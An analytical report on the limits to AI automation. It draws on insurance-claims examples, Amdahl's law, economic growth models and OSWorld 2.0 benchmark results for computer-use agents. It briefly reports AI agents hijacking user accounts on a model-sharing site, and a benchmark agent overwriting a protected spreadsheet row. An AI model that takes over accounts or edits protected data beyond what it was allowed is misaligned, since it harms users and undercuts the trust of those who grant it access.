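# What Would Still Limit AI Automation: Context, Verification, Liability and Physical Constraints

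## What counts as a remaining limit

AI automation is the use of artificial intelligence to do work that people would otherwise do. Much of that work happens on computers, where companies increasingly use computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software as a person does, through screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. These agents are getting more reliable. They are also well suited to parallel execution, in which many copies run at once on separate tasks, on parts of one task or on repeated attempts at it. How far automation can go depends on what would still limit it if reliability and parallel execution improved as far as they could.

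If an insurance claims office had AI agents that never misclicked or pasted a policy number into the wrong box, and could copy them a thousand times at almost no cost, claims would still be delayed. The causes of those delays are the remaining limits.

Project Nemo, at the German insurer Allianz, shows part of what counts as a remaining limit. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the project, which has handled small Australian claims for spoiled food since July 2025. A customer might claim 250 Australian dollars for food that thawed when a storm cut the power. In under five minutes, seven agents plan the work, guard the data, check the policy, look up the weather, look for fraud, calculate the payout and audit the whole process. A claims professional then reads their summary and decides whether to pay. The customer gets an answer within a day, sometimes within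 hours, instead of several days. Even if the wait is only four hours, the agents account for about 2% of it. Agents a thousand times faster would save the customer less than five minutes, because the rest of the wait comes from the human decision, the payment, and any queue for either.

Claims for damaged houses take far longer to settle. *Homeowners Insurance Claims Satisfaction Improves as Repair Cycle Times Improve* (2026), by the market-research company JD Power, surveyed 5,093 American homeowners who had filed property claims. Repairs took 29.6 days on average, and the final payment came after 40.7 days. Even if paperwork filled the whole gap between those figures, AI agents that completed it instantly would cut the total by 11 days, or 27%, leaving about 30 days to get the house repaired.

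### The test and the four candidates

A remaining limit is a constraint that would still cap output if AI agents operated computers without error and copies of them were cheap. If a bottleneck, such as a delay in closing claims, would disappear under both conditions, it came only from poor software use or a shortage of workers.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes a small trial in which a writer at the research institute gave AI agents three tasks from the writer's own job. One agent, asked to move a finished article from Google Docs to a publishing site, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. That is a failure of computer operation, so the test excludes it, and agents have improved a good deal since. Another model drafted an article that fell short partly because it knew too little about the writer's preferences. This does count as a remaining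 limit, because being able to operate a computer doesn't tell an agent what its employer likes, though the writer thought this kind of information should be easy enough to supply.

Four candidates look likely to pass the test: context, verification, liability, and physical time and equipment.

Context is the information an agent needs to do a task properly. It limits output when the agent cannot take it all into account at once, is not allowed to read it, or cannot find it because nobody has written it down. Washington State's new insurance claims rules, in force since October 18, 2026, seem to be based on the assumption that some context is unwritten. According to Insurance Journal's *Washington Updates Insurance Claims Handling Rules, Sets New Deadlines* (2026), insurers may not deny a claim without an investigation, and they may not base that investigation on a database alone.

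Verification means checking that an output is correct and is what the customer wanted. It limits output when adding agents does not add the time or skill needed for checking. Some work is easy to check. In Allianz's German pet insurance, software reads the vet's invoice, compares the date and policy number with the insurer's records, and passes doubtful cases to human experts. Even so, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that only 49.7% of pet claims were fully automated in 2025.

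Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of harm, usually by paying compensation. It limits output when nobody who could pay is willing to take on that duty for work an agent does alone. A claims office, for example, risks repeating one bad procedure thousands of times. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health-policy organisation, describes a case in which the US Department of Labor alleged that a large administrator of health claims had automatically denied claims in bulk without judging the medical need in each. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients. The process may not have involved AI, but an office with a thousand agents could repeat the mistake very quickly. Insurers who might cover such a risk have become more cautious. An insurance executive said in Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability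 and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) that many insurers "tapped their brakes" after AI agents from OpenAI hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Physical constraints are the time, materials and equipment that a task needs outside the computer. They limit output when a step has a minimum duration, or when machines, sites or skilled workers are in limited supply. They also affect work that looks like desk work, such as handling insurance claims. Santiago (2026) reports in *California law shifts smoke damage burden to insurers* that California now presumes wildfire smoke caused a homeowner's smoke damage unless the insurer proves otherwise. Under the law, the insurer also pays for the testing, which requires someone to go to the house.

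Any of the four limits could be the weak link, a necessary step that is scarce and so holds back the whole process, however abundant the other steps become. The list may also be incomplete. Epoch AI observes that when AI takes over one task in a job, the bottleneck moves to another, and that people often can't identify the next bottleneck until they run into it.

### Five reasons why automation may be slow

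Many things that slow automation are not remaining limits. In *Lizka's Shortform*, a set of notes on the discussion forum LessWrong, Lizka sorts the causes of delay into five groups: raw performance, verification and trust, an intrinsic premium on "the human factor", adoption lag, and deliberate protection of human work. Lizka thinks people focus too much on raw performance and consider little else besides some adoption lag.

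Raw performance covers everything today's systems cannot do, and only some of these limits pass the test. Lizka includes what the post calls interface mismatch, where a model could do the task but cannot handle the diagram or program it involves. Flawless computer operation would remove that limit. Lizka also includes trouble staying coherent over long stretches of work, which remains as a limit under context, and physical labour, which remains under physical constraints. Poor judgement is harder to classify. An agent that never misclicks can still misread a policy, so on a strict reading poor judgement passes the test too. But better models should reduce it, and until then its main effect on an office is the need for checking, so it makes sense to count it under verification.

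Everything in Lizka's verification and trust category counts as a remaining limit except the fear of botched software. The category includes work that the user cannot easily check, the worry that an AI system will fail badly in some rare case where a person would not, and doubt about who is responsible for a mistake, which this report calls liability.

Adoption lag does not count as a remaining limit. It occurs when AI can do the work, people would generally prefer that it did, and no law forbids it, but a person still does it because nobody has made the change. This delays output without capping it. The label should apply only when there is no other reason for the delay. Airline autopilots, for example, have been standard since the 1980s and can land an aircraft in poor visibility, yet airliners still have two pilots. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI’s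 Uneven Progress* attributes this to "human, legal, and cultural constraints", which means somebody has reasons for wanting pilots there. Landing is also only part of what pilots do, so the case proves less than it first appears to.

The human premium and deliberate protection do not sort so neatly.

### Three hard cases

One possible remaining limit is a rule that a licensed person must sign. American states have been writing such rules for health insurance. Four passed laws in 2025 barring AI from denying care as medically unnecessary or refusing advance approval, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), from the research office of the Kansas legislature. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* lists four more in 2026: Washington, Georgia, Iowa and Utah. The new laws let AI do much of the processing, but in Washington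 only a licensed health professional may refuse advance approval on grounds of medical necessity, and AI may not be the sole basis for the refusal.

As worded, the test counts a rule like this as a remaining limit, because no number of perfect agents could lawfully issue the refusal. But the rule limits only refusals. Approvals generally do not need a person, so an insurer short of reviewers can always clear its queue by approving requests.

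One way to tell whether a rule requiring a human does more than protect jobs is to imagine its repeal and ask whether anyone would still want the person there. A Florida bill, HB 527, as described in the staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026), would have required a person to analyse a claim independently of any AI system and review the accuracy of the system's output before denying the claim or reducing a payment. The insurer would also have had to record that person's name. The independent analysis is verification, and the name bears on liability because it gives a regulator or a court somebody to question. Both needs would remain if such a rule were repealed. The same would not be true of a rule that required a signature but no reading.

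Hospital and doctor groups backed the Florida bill and insurance groups opposed it, according to WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025). Hospitals and doctors had money at stake, since they get paid when claims go through, but they were not claims handlers protecting their own jobs. The House passed the bill on March 5, 2026, and it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. New Jersey has a similar proposal for home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*).

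Allianz's claims handling is close to a natural experiment on repeal. The company says that "payout decisions are never automated" for Australian food claims, citing governance and trust, but it automates nearly half of its German pet insurance claims from end to end. Both kinds of claim are small and simple, so at this size the human decision looks more like company policy than something the work requires. Rejections are different. In Australia, Allianz sends likely ones to experienced handlers, much as the new state laws would require.

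Suppose the document that would settle a claim is a form the agent has no permission to open. Neither more skill nor more copies of the agent would help. Whether this passes the test for a remaining limit depends on why the agent lacks permission. If an administrator could easily grant access but hasn't yet, the problem is adoption lag and fails the test. If the law forbids the use, it passes. KFF gives Maryland as an example of a state that bars reviewers of medical claims from using patient data beyond its intended purpose. Either way, the locked form belongs under context, but it differs from unrecorded context, which is information that nobody has written anywhere the agent can read. A single grant of access can open a whole archive to every copy of the agent, whereas somebody has to find out unrecorded facts, often one claim at a time.

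In the concert example, Lizka would pay more to hear the cellist Yo-Yo Ma than a robot, simply out of preference. Nothing in principle caps the output if it is defined as the sound, but if it is defined as Yo-Yo Ma playing, agents can never supply any of it. Under the second definition, the concert passes the test without showing anything about automation. The test should therefore apply only to work whose buyer does not care who does it. That excludes the concert, although a taste for human work might still decide where a good deal of money goes.

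The proviso does not exclude everything in Lizka's category. One example is testimony, such as a user's account of their own experience, which only that person can give. In the claims office, it is the customer's memory of what was in the freezer. The insurer may not care who processes the claim and still need that memory, so testimony counts as a remaining limit, as a form of unrecorded context. Another example is the therapist whose patient does the exercises because a real person is waiting to hear about them. The human is part of how that treatment works, and the proviso does not clearly include or exclude this case.

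### Speed, quantity and permission

Remaining limits also differ in what they restrict. Some restrict speed, the shortest time in which one case can be finished. For example, an insurer can't make plaster dry faster by adding more agents. Others restrict quantity, the number of cases that can be finished in a week. Others involve permission, where the office isn't allowed to close a case without a certain person's consent, however much time and staff it has.

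Some invented numbers show how the three differ. A storm brings in 10,000 claims. The office runs 1,000 agents, each taking five minutes per claim. Every decision also needs approval from one of ten employees, who work eight-hour days and spend six minutes on each decision. When the rule covers only denials, assume that one claim in ten is denied.

| Change to the office | Agents' work | People's work |
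|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes | 12.5 days |
| Twice as many agents | 25 minutes | 12.5 days |
| Twice as many people | 50 minutes | 6.25 days |
| People decide denials only, at six minutes each | 50 minutes | 1.25 days |
| People decide denials only, with 30 minutes of independent analysis each | 50 minutes | 6.25 days |
| No human decision at all | 50 minutes | none |

Doubling the agents saves 25 minutes out of nearly two weeks. Hiring more people eases the staff shortage, but every claim still needs a person's approval. Requiring approval only for denials saves far more time, but if the rule also requires a proper analysis, it saves no more than doubling the staff would. Debates about whether there should be "a human in the loop" can easily miss this difference, because the phrase covers both a six-minute glance and a half-hour study.

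A legal limit on AI can be removed by a change in the law, and it can apply to one insurance claim but not to another like it. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and KFF notes that this could nullify state rules on claims review. Those rules probably don't cover many American workers even now, because most people with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law would likely shield such plans from the rules. Two patients with the same illness and the same treatment could therefore have different rights to a human decision, depending on who funds their plans.

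Even with these changes, a storm-damaged house would need its month of repairs, whether the approval took 50 minutes or 12 days. But not all of that month is physical work. JD Power found that more serious repairs were finished over two weeks sooner when homeowners used a contractor from their insurer's approved network, partly because the work started earlier. Some of the delay is therefore time spent waiting for a builder, which agents that are good at scheduling might shorten.

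## Why the slowest necessary step limits the whole

When one step in a process gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used this observation to argue that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because part of any program has to run in sequence. Computer scientists call the resulting formula Amdahl's law, and it applies equally well to office work.

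### One process

A process might take ten hours, of which six are computer work that an agent could do and four are other work, such as inspecting a house. If agents do the computer work ten times faster, it takes 36 minutes instead of six hours. The whole process then takes 4.6 hours, so it is about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if the agents needed no time at all, the other four hours would remain, so improving the agents can make the process at most 2.5 times as fast.

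For the general formula, let f be the share of the original time that gets faster, and let s be how many times faster it gets. The untouched part still takes 1 − f of the original time, and the faster part takes f/s. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 2.5 when f is 0.6. Most of the time saved comes from the early increases in s. Going from agents that are ten times faster to infinitely fast ones saves only another 36 minutes, so taking an hour off the inspection would save more time.

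The maximum speedup can be very small. It is a factor of 1.02 for Allianz's food claims, where agents account for about 2% of a four-hour wait, and 1.37 for the American house claims, where paperwork takes up at most 27% of the time.

Amdahl's law in this form describes how much faster a single case gets done. How many cases get done depends on what fills the other four hours. Plaster can dry in a thousand houses at once, but a specialist who must give each case four hours of attention can finish only two in an eight-hour day, however fast the agents are. If she used to do the computer work as well, handing it to agents would raise her output to 2.5 times its previous level, because each case would take four hours of her time instead of ten. But if agents were already doing that work alongside her, faster agents would add nothing to her weekly total.

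### From one process to an economy

An economy is more flexible than a sequence of fixed steps. When software gets cheaper, firms use more of it and try to use less of other inputs. Economists measure how easily firms can make this switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is between zero and one, some substitution is possible, but every input is essential, and output stays limited even with an unlimited amount of one input if the others are fixed.

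The standard way to put this into an equation is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function. With software S, everything else X, and weights a and b for their importance, output Y is:

Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·S^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This looks forbidding, but it becomes simple when σ is one half, because (σ−1)/σ is then −1:

1/Y = a/X + b/S

This has the same form as Amdahl's sum. 1/Y can be read as the effort needed per unit of output, with each input contributing a term. In competitive markets, software's fraction of that sum equals its share of total costs, c. If software becomes unlimited, its term, b/S, falls to zero and 1 − c of the sum remains, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c).

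Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, so unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For other elasticities the general result is:

gain = (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which cuts the gain to less than 1%. They also consider a case in which AI does all cognitive work without limit. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so c is one third. Even then, GDP rises by only about 19%.

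Those gains seem too small, partly because the calculation holds every other task fixed. It assumes that the programmers and accountants whose work is automated do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks instead, along with any equipment they used, and did as well there as the people already doing them, the quantity of everything else would also rise by a factor of 1/(1 − c). The exponent in the formula would then become 1/(1 − σ).

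| Elasticity | Unlimited software, nobody moves | Unlimited software, everyone moves | Unlimited cognitive work, nobody moves | Unlimited cognitive work, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, moving the workers roughly quadruples the gain from unlimited cognitive work. The true figure would lie between the two columns, depending on how many accountants could become good electricians and how long that took. Jones and Tonetti let workers move between tasks in their full model, so the 19% is best read as the immediate effect.

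The elasticity matters at least as much, and the evidence on it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that finds an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds for σ, because a firm that can hand whole tasks to machines has more flexibility than one that can only rebalance a fixed set of tasks. But an average across the economy is little help in judging how far, for instance, a better weather database can replace a house inspection.

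Computers provide a more direct clue. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy should have kept growing. Instead, Jones and Tonetti report that the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Their data are from 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI, but they cover several decades in which computing got much cheaper.

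### Chains that fail at one link

Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is a well-known source in economics for the idea that one poor step can spoil all the others. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts that the theory is named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though thousands of other parts worked.

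Kremer multiplied the quality of each step instead of adding up time or cost. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, only about 35% of products come out sound. Perfecting one step raises that share to 39%, but if the other nine were already perfect, it would raise the share from 90% to 100%. Fixing a weak step is therefore worth more when the other steps are better.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this to AI in their paper *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so automating one task frees time for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claims handler writes letters and judges claims, each at 80% quality, for a combined 64%. An AI system then takes over the letters at the same 80% quality. If she reaches 95% on judging claims because she can now spend her whole day on it, the combined quality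 rises to 76%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating part of a job can raise a worker's pay, and that adding up the tasks AI could do in a job overstates how many workers it will displace.

### Seventy years of automation

An earlier model in Aghion, Jones and Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. Jones and Tonetti's main contribution is to quantify that process and estimate how much weak links have mattered in the past.

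In Jones and Tonetti's account, either people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automating a task brings almost no immediate gain, because firms switch from people to machines just when the costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at their tasks faster than people improve at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950.

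In one thought experiment, automation stops in 1950. Machines keep improving at their actual rate, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become ever cheaper, so capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Rapid progress on such a small part of the economy adds little to growth. Productivity, meaning output beyond what extra workers and machines would explain, actually grew by 1.2% a year. Stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of that growth.

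This result supports both sceptics and optimists about AI. As the sceptics say, getting better at tasks that machines already do has limited value. But nearly all the growth came from machines taking over tasks that had been weak links, and this continued for seventy years.

The 87% depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks have, on average, higher labour costs than the tasks people keep. This lets them attribute most of the measured rise in labour productivity to automation and little to people getting better at their work. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard. The assumption seems reasonable as an average, and they point out that other researchers could test it.

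The measurement is less reliable because nobody has records of what fraction of American tasks machines did in 1957. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list tasks essential to each industry and estimate how automated each task was in different years. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in the January draft they described it as the key "weak link" in their results. That description is fair, because if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which is too small to support the 87% figure. The elasticity matters less. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the freeze would still have removed at least 57% of productivity growth, and at 0.5 it would have removed more than all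 of it.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some research tasks, which produce more ideas. This feedback speeds up growth, but weak links slow it down.

The model has two calibrations. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income marks the point in the equations where machines do every task, including making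 more and better machines; a real economy would not reach it.

These numbers come from the draft of March 29, 2026, which warns that they may change. In the January version, the frozen economy lost "essentially all" of its productivity growth, not 87%. The slides for a May 1 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), show little change in the slow scenario, but growth in the fast one accelerates more sharply and passes 13%. The blog Bayesian Investor, which reviewed a later draft, puts the 13% in 2040 and the elasticity at 0.2. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on November 23. The mechanism has stayed the same throughout, so it deserves more trust than any particular date.

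Other economists expect something between the two scenarios. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They say they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but doubt that those capabilities will turn into GDP fast enough for double-digit growth.

### Can people get around the weak links?

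Dominic Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his points still apply. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them up, because improving that task would be the most profitable.

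This objection is strong when the bottleneck is technical. If house inspections delayed every insurance claim, insurers would pay a lot for a drone that could do them. Money removes other kinds of bottleneck less directly. An insurer can buy the drone, but a regulator still has to accept its report.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do each task, besides ordinary machines and people. Their numbers could grow as fast as companies invested in them, which would greatly ease the shortage of slow-growing human labour for any task they can do. But for a task they cannot do, or that the law does not let them do, their productivity in the model is zero, so adding more of them does not help. Coey's proposal therefore helps most with shortages of workers, which the test for a remaining limit already excludes.

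He also suggests that AI could help people with tasks that only they can do, which fits everyday experience better. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, never both together. But a doctor might use AI to prepare for a consultation that she still conducts herself. If AI makes people faster at such tasks, the weak link gets stronger, and growth need not depend on full automation.

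The model also doesn't treat AI that improves AI separately. All ideas go into a single stock, so a better method for training models counts the same as a better tractor. Coey thinks AI could also make research more productive by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If so, rates estimated from the past would be too low. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

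The blogger Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some kinds of work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots should be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Bayesian Investor also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

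If that forecast about robots is right, the slow scenario is wrong. However, the elasticity could still matter once human labour no longer limits output. Bayesian Investor argues that it would not, but also predicts in the same post that energy will limit growth after 2030. If energy is essential and slow to expand, a low elasticity makes its scarcity more damaging, as it did with labour. Robots would change which input is scarce and might well help to build power stations, but the same formula would apply until those stations were running.

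People can also redesign a process so that it needs less of the slow step. If the insurer in the ten-hour example decides that only one house in five needs the four-hour inspection, the average claim needs 0.8 hours of inspection instead of four. With instant agents doing the other steps, claims move 12.5 times as fast on average as in the original process, though each inspected claim still takes four hours. The f in Amdahl's formula describes how an office works now, which a manager with cheap agents has good reason to change.

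Jones and Tonetti's model leaves little room for this kind of redesign because its set of tasks is fixed, and they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. One of their examples is tilling the soil, which people did by hand, then with an ox, and now do with a GPS-guided tractor. But many farmers have stopped tilling and plant straight into the stubble of the last crop. A model with a fixed list of tasks will tend to overstate how long a task holds back output, because a task that seems essential can turn out to be optional.

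### What this means for a particular limit

The model gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would matter, based on the limit's share of costs and the elasticity. But a step that accounts for a small share of costs today can still be essential. A human approval might cost 1% of what an insurer spends on a claim. Making approvals free would save very little, while losing them would stop payments if every claim needs one.

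Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become ten times less productive, output at first falls by 68%. The CES formula gives that 68% fall at an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 but a fall of only about 8% at 0.5, so the result is very sensitive to a number nobody knows precisely. The direction is still plausible. Neely's example is Delta, whose automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving, delaying more than 1,000 flights. Jones concludes more broadly that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its dangers, because damage to one link can cause large losses.

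Some of the limits do not fit the model well. A legal ban, for example, is not the same as low productivity. The CES function also describes quantities but not time, so it cannot represent the minimum length of a drug trial. It does not include queues either, so it cannot show how long work waits for a reviewer who is nearly always busy.

It also cannot show which tasks will stay scarce. Jones and Tonetti tried versions in which people always keep a few per cent of tasks, in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in which machines eventually do everything. Their long-run outcomes differ enormously. If 5% of tasks always need people, unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by only about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, provided the human work stays the same. Yet in the slow scenario, the growth paths for all three versions are indistinguishable for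 the next 75 years. Economic statistics could therefore look the same for decades whether or not context, verification, liability or physical constraints were permanent limits. Finding out whether they are permanent requires examining the individual steps.

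## What reliable computer use and many parallel agents would remove

AI agents can already do many of the steps in office work, but not reliably. Better models should remove some of their mistakes, while others point to limits that would remain. Telling the two kinds apart requires some knowledge of how agents work and fail.

### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a request, such as filing an expenses claim, and the agent's software sends this to an AI model along with a screenshot. The model uses the screenshot to select an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing some text or running a command. The software performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This continues until the model marks the task as done or the agent reaches its step limit.

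The model sees only one screen at a time, so it has to look for information elsewhere and keep track of what it found. It also acts on a view of the screen that is slightly out of date. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which presents test tasks for computer-use agents, gives an example from a hotel-booking task in which a pop-up drifts across the page. The agent clicks where it saw the close button, but by then the button has moved.

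Many agents avoid the screen when they can. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on these tasks writing code, calling other programs directly or editing files. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface. Some agents can also send several clicks and keystrokes in a batch before looking at the screen again.

### How errors compound

Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task when it sent them one at a time. If a single error ruins the task, the probabilities of getting each action right multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring theory, so an agent that gets each action right with probability p completes n actions without error with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per action, it would complete about 4% of tasks with 318 actions. At 99.9% it would complete 73%, and at 99.99% it would complete 97%. Raising reliability per action by less than one percentage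 point can therefore make an agent that nearly always fails succeed most of the time.

This formula fits some of the evidence well. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks, which corresponds to 99.4% reliability per action. At that reliability, an agent would complete 83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, which take about 30 actions each. Leading agents score between 79% and 83% there.

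The fit is partly luck, though. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it sent one action at a time, averaging 190 actions per task. When it sent actions in batches, it averaged 482 actions per task and completed 20.6%. If each action had carried the same risk of failure as before, it would have completed only 1.4%.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because many actions, such as scrolling and waiting, carry little risk, and because errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads an expenses policy once may fill in twenty fields wrongly.

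Agents can repair mistakes too. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong but fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its actions do lasting damage, and its success rate over 318 actions rises from 4% to 73%. The agents that XLANG Lab and collaborators studied got little of this benefit. Each spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

### What goes wrong on longer tasks

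Computer use looks close to solved on short tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an improved version of OSWorld, whose original tasks take a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim. It learns the rules from a tutorial, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and gets the employee's details from an old report. Halfway through, a new email may arrive that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent can ask a simulated user about it. Grading software then checks the result against a list of checkpoints, with an average of 27 per task. Full completion means passing every checkpoint, and partial credit depends on how many the agent passed.

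The best agent in the June tests, Opus 4.8 with batching, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest. It had usually made real progress on those tasks, but partial progress isn't enough for work such as paying claims, where the whole task has to be done correctly.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents also struggled with many short tasks. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, 44% had an average partial credit below 30%.

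*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes few of the agents' failures to poor clicking or coding. More often, agents dropped a requirement from their instructions, such as a file format or naming rule. They also missed updates. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the approval rules and then the budget partway through, but agents often kept to their original plan. When information was missing, some agents guessed or left it out. Weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Agents also skipped checks. One read the expenses rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim without checking that the form was right.

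Agents failed the purchasing task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. An agent can therefore get better at operating software without getting better at noticing what its colleagues have decided.

Evidence from other benchmarks supports this. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five older benchmarks and classified 122 as genuine. Poor planning and poor checking together caused more of these than errors in carrying out actions did. Some agents, for example, kept repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect.

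Dong and colleagues also found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault. In most of these, the grading software had rejected a correct result, and in the rest the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. On OSWorld, the proportion was 17.5%. If the same proportion applied to Opus 4.8's failures on OSWorld-Verified, the model's true score would be about 86%, not 83.5%. But Dong and colleagues did not review recorded successes, some of which could also be wrong.

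### Progress since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly. The table compares some of the best results on Steel.dev's public leaderboard, as of late November 2026, with the June result.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's creators, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
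| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, which also helped create it |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, on the August version |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on tasks that need no internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Full completion has risen by about half since June, excluding Fable 5.1, which was tested differently. Partial credit has also risen, but agents with more partial credit don't always complete more tasks. For example, Simular Sai earned more partial credit than Opus 5 but fully completed fewer tasks. Small differences within a column mean little because the testers used different tasks and settings. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the best agents may already do better.

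Agents are also getting faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports 72.6% partial credit at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. People take a median of 1.6 hours per task on the full benchmark, so agents are probably already faster than a skilled person on many of these tasks, though less likely to finish them correctly.

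Prices have fallen too. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per fully completed task. Simular Sai costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. But a customer who doesn't know which 28% of the results are right has to check all of them, and checking work that normally takes 1.6 hours could easily cost more than $56.

### Why an agent can succeed once and fail the next time

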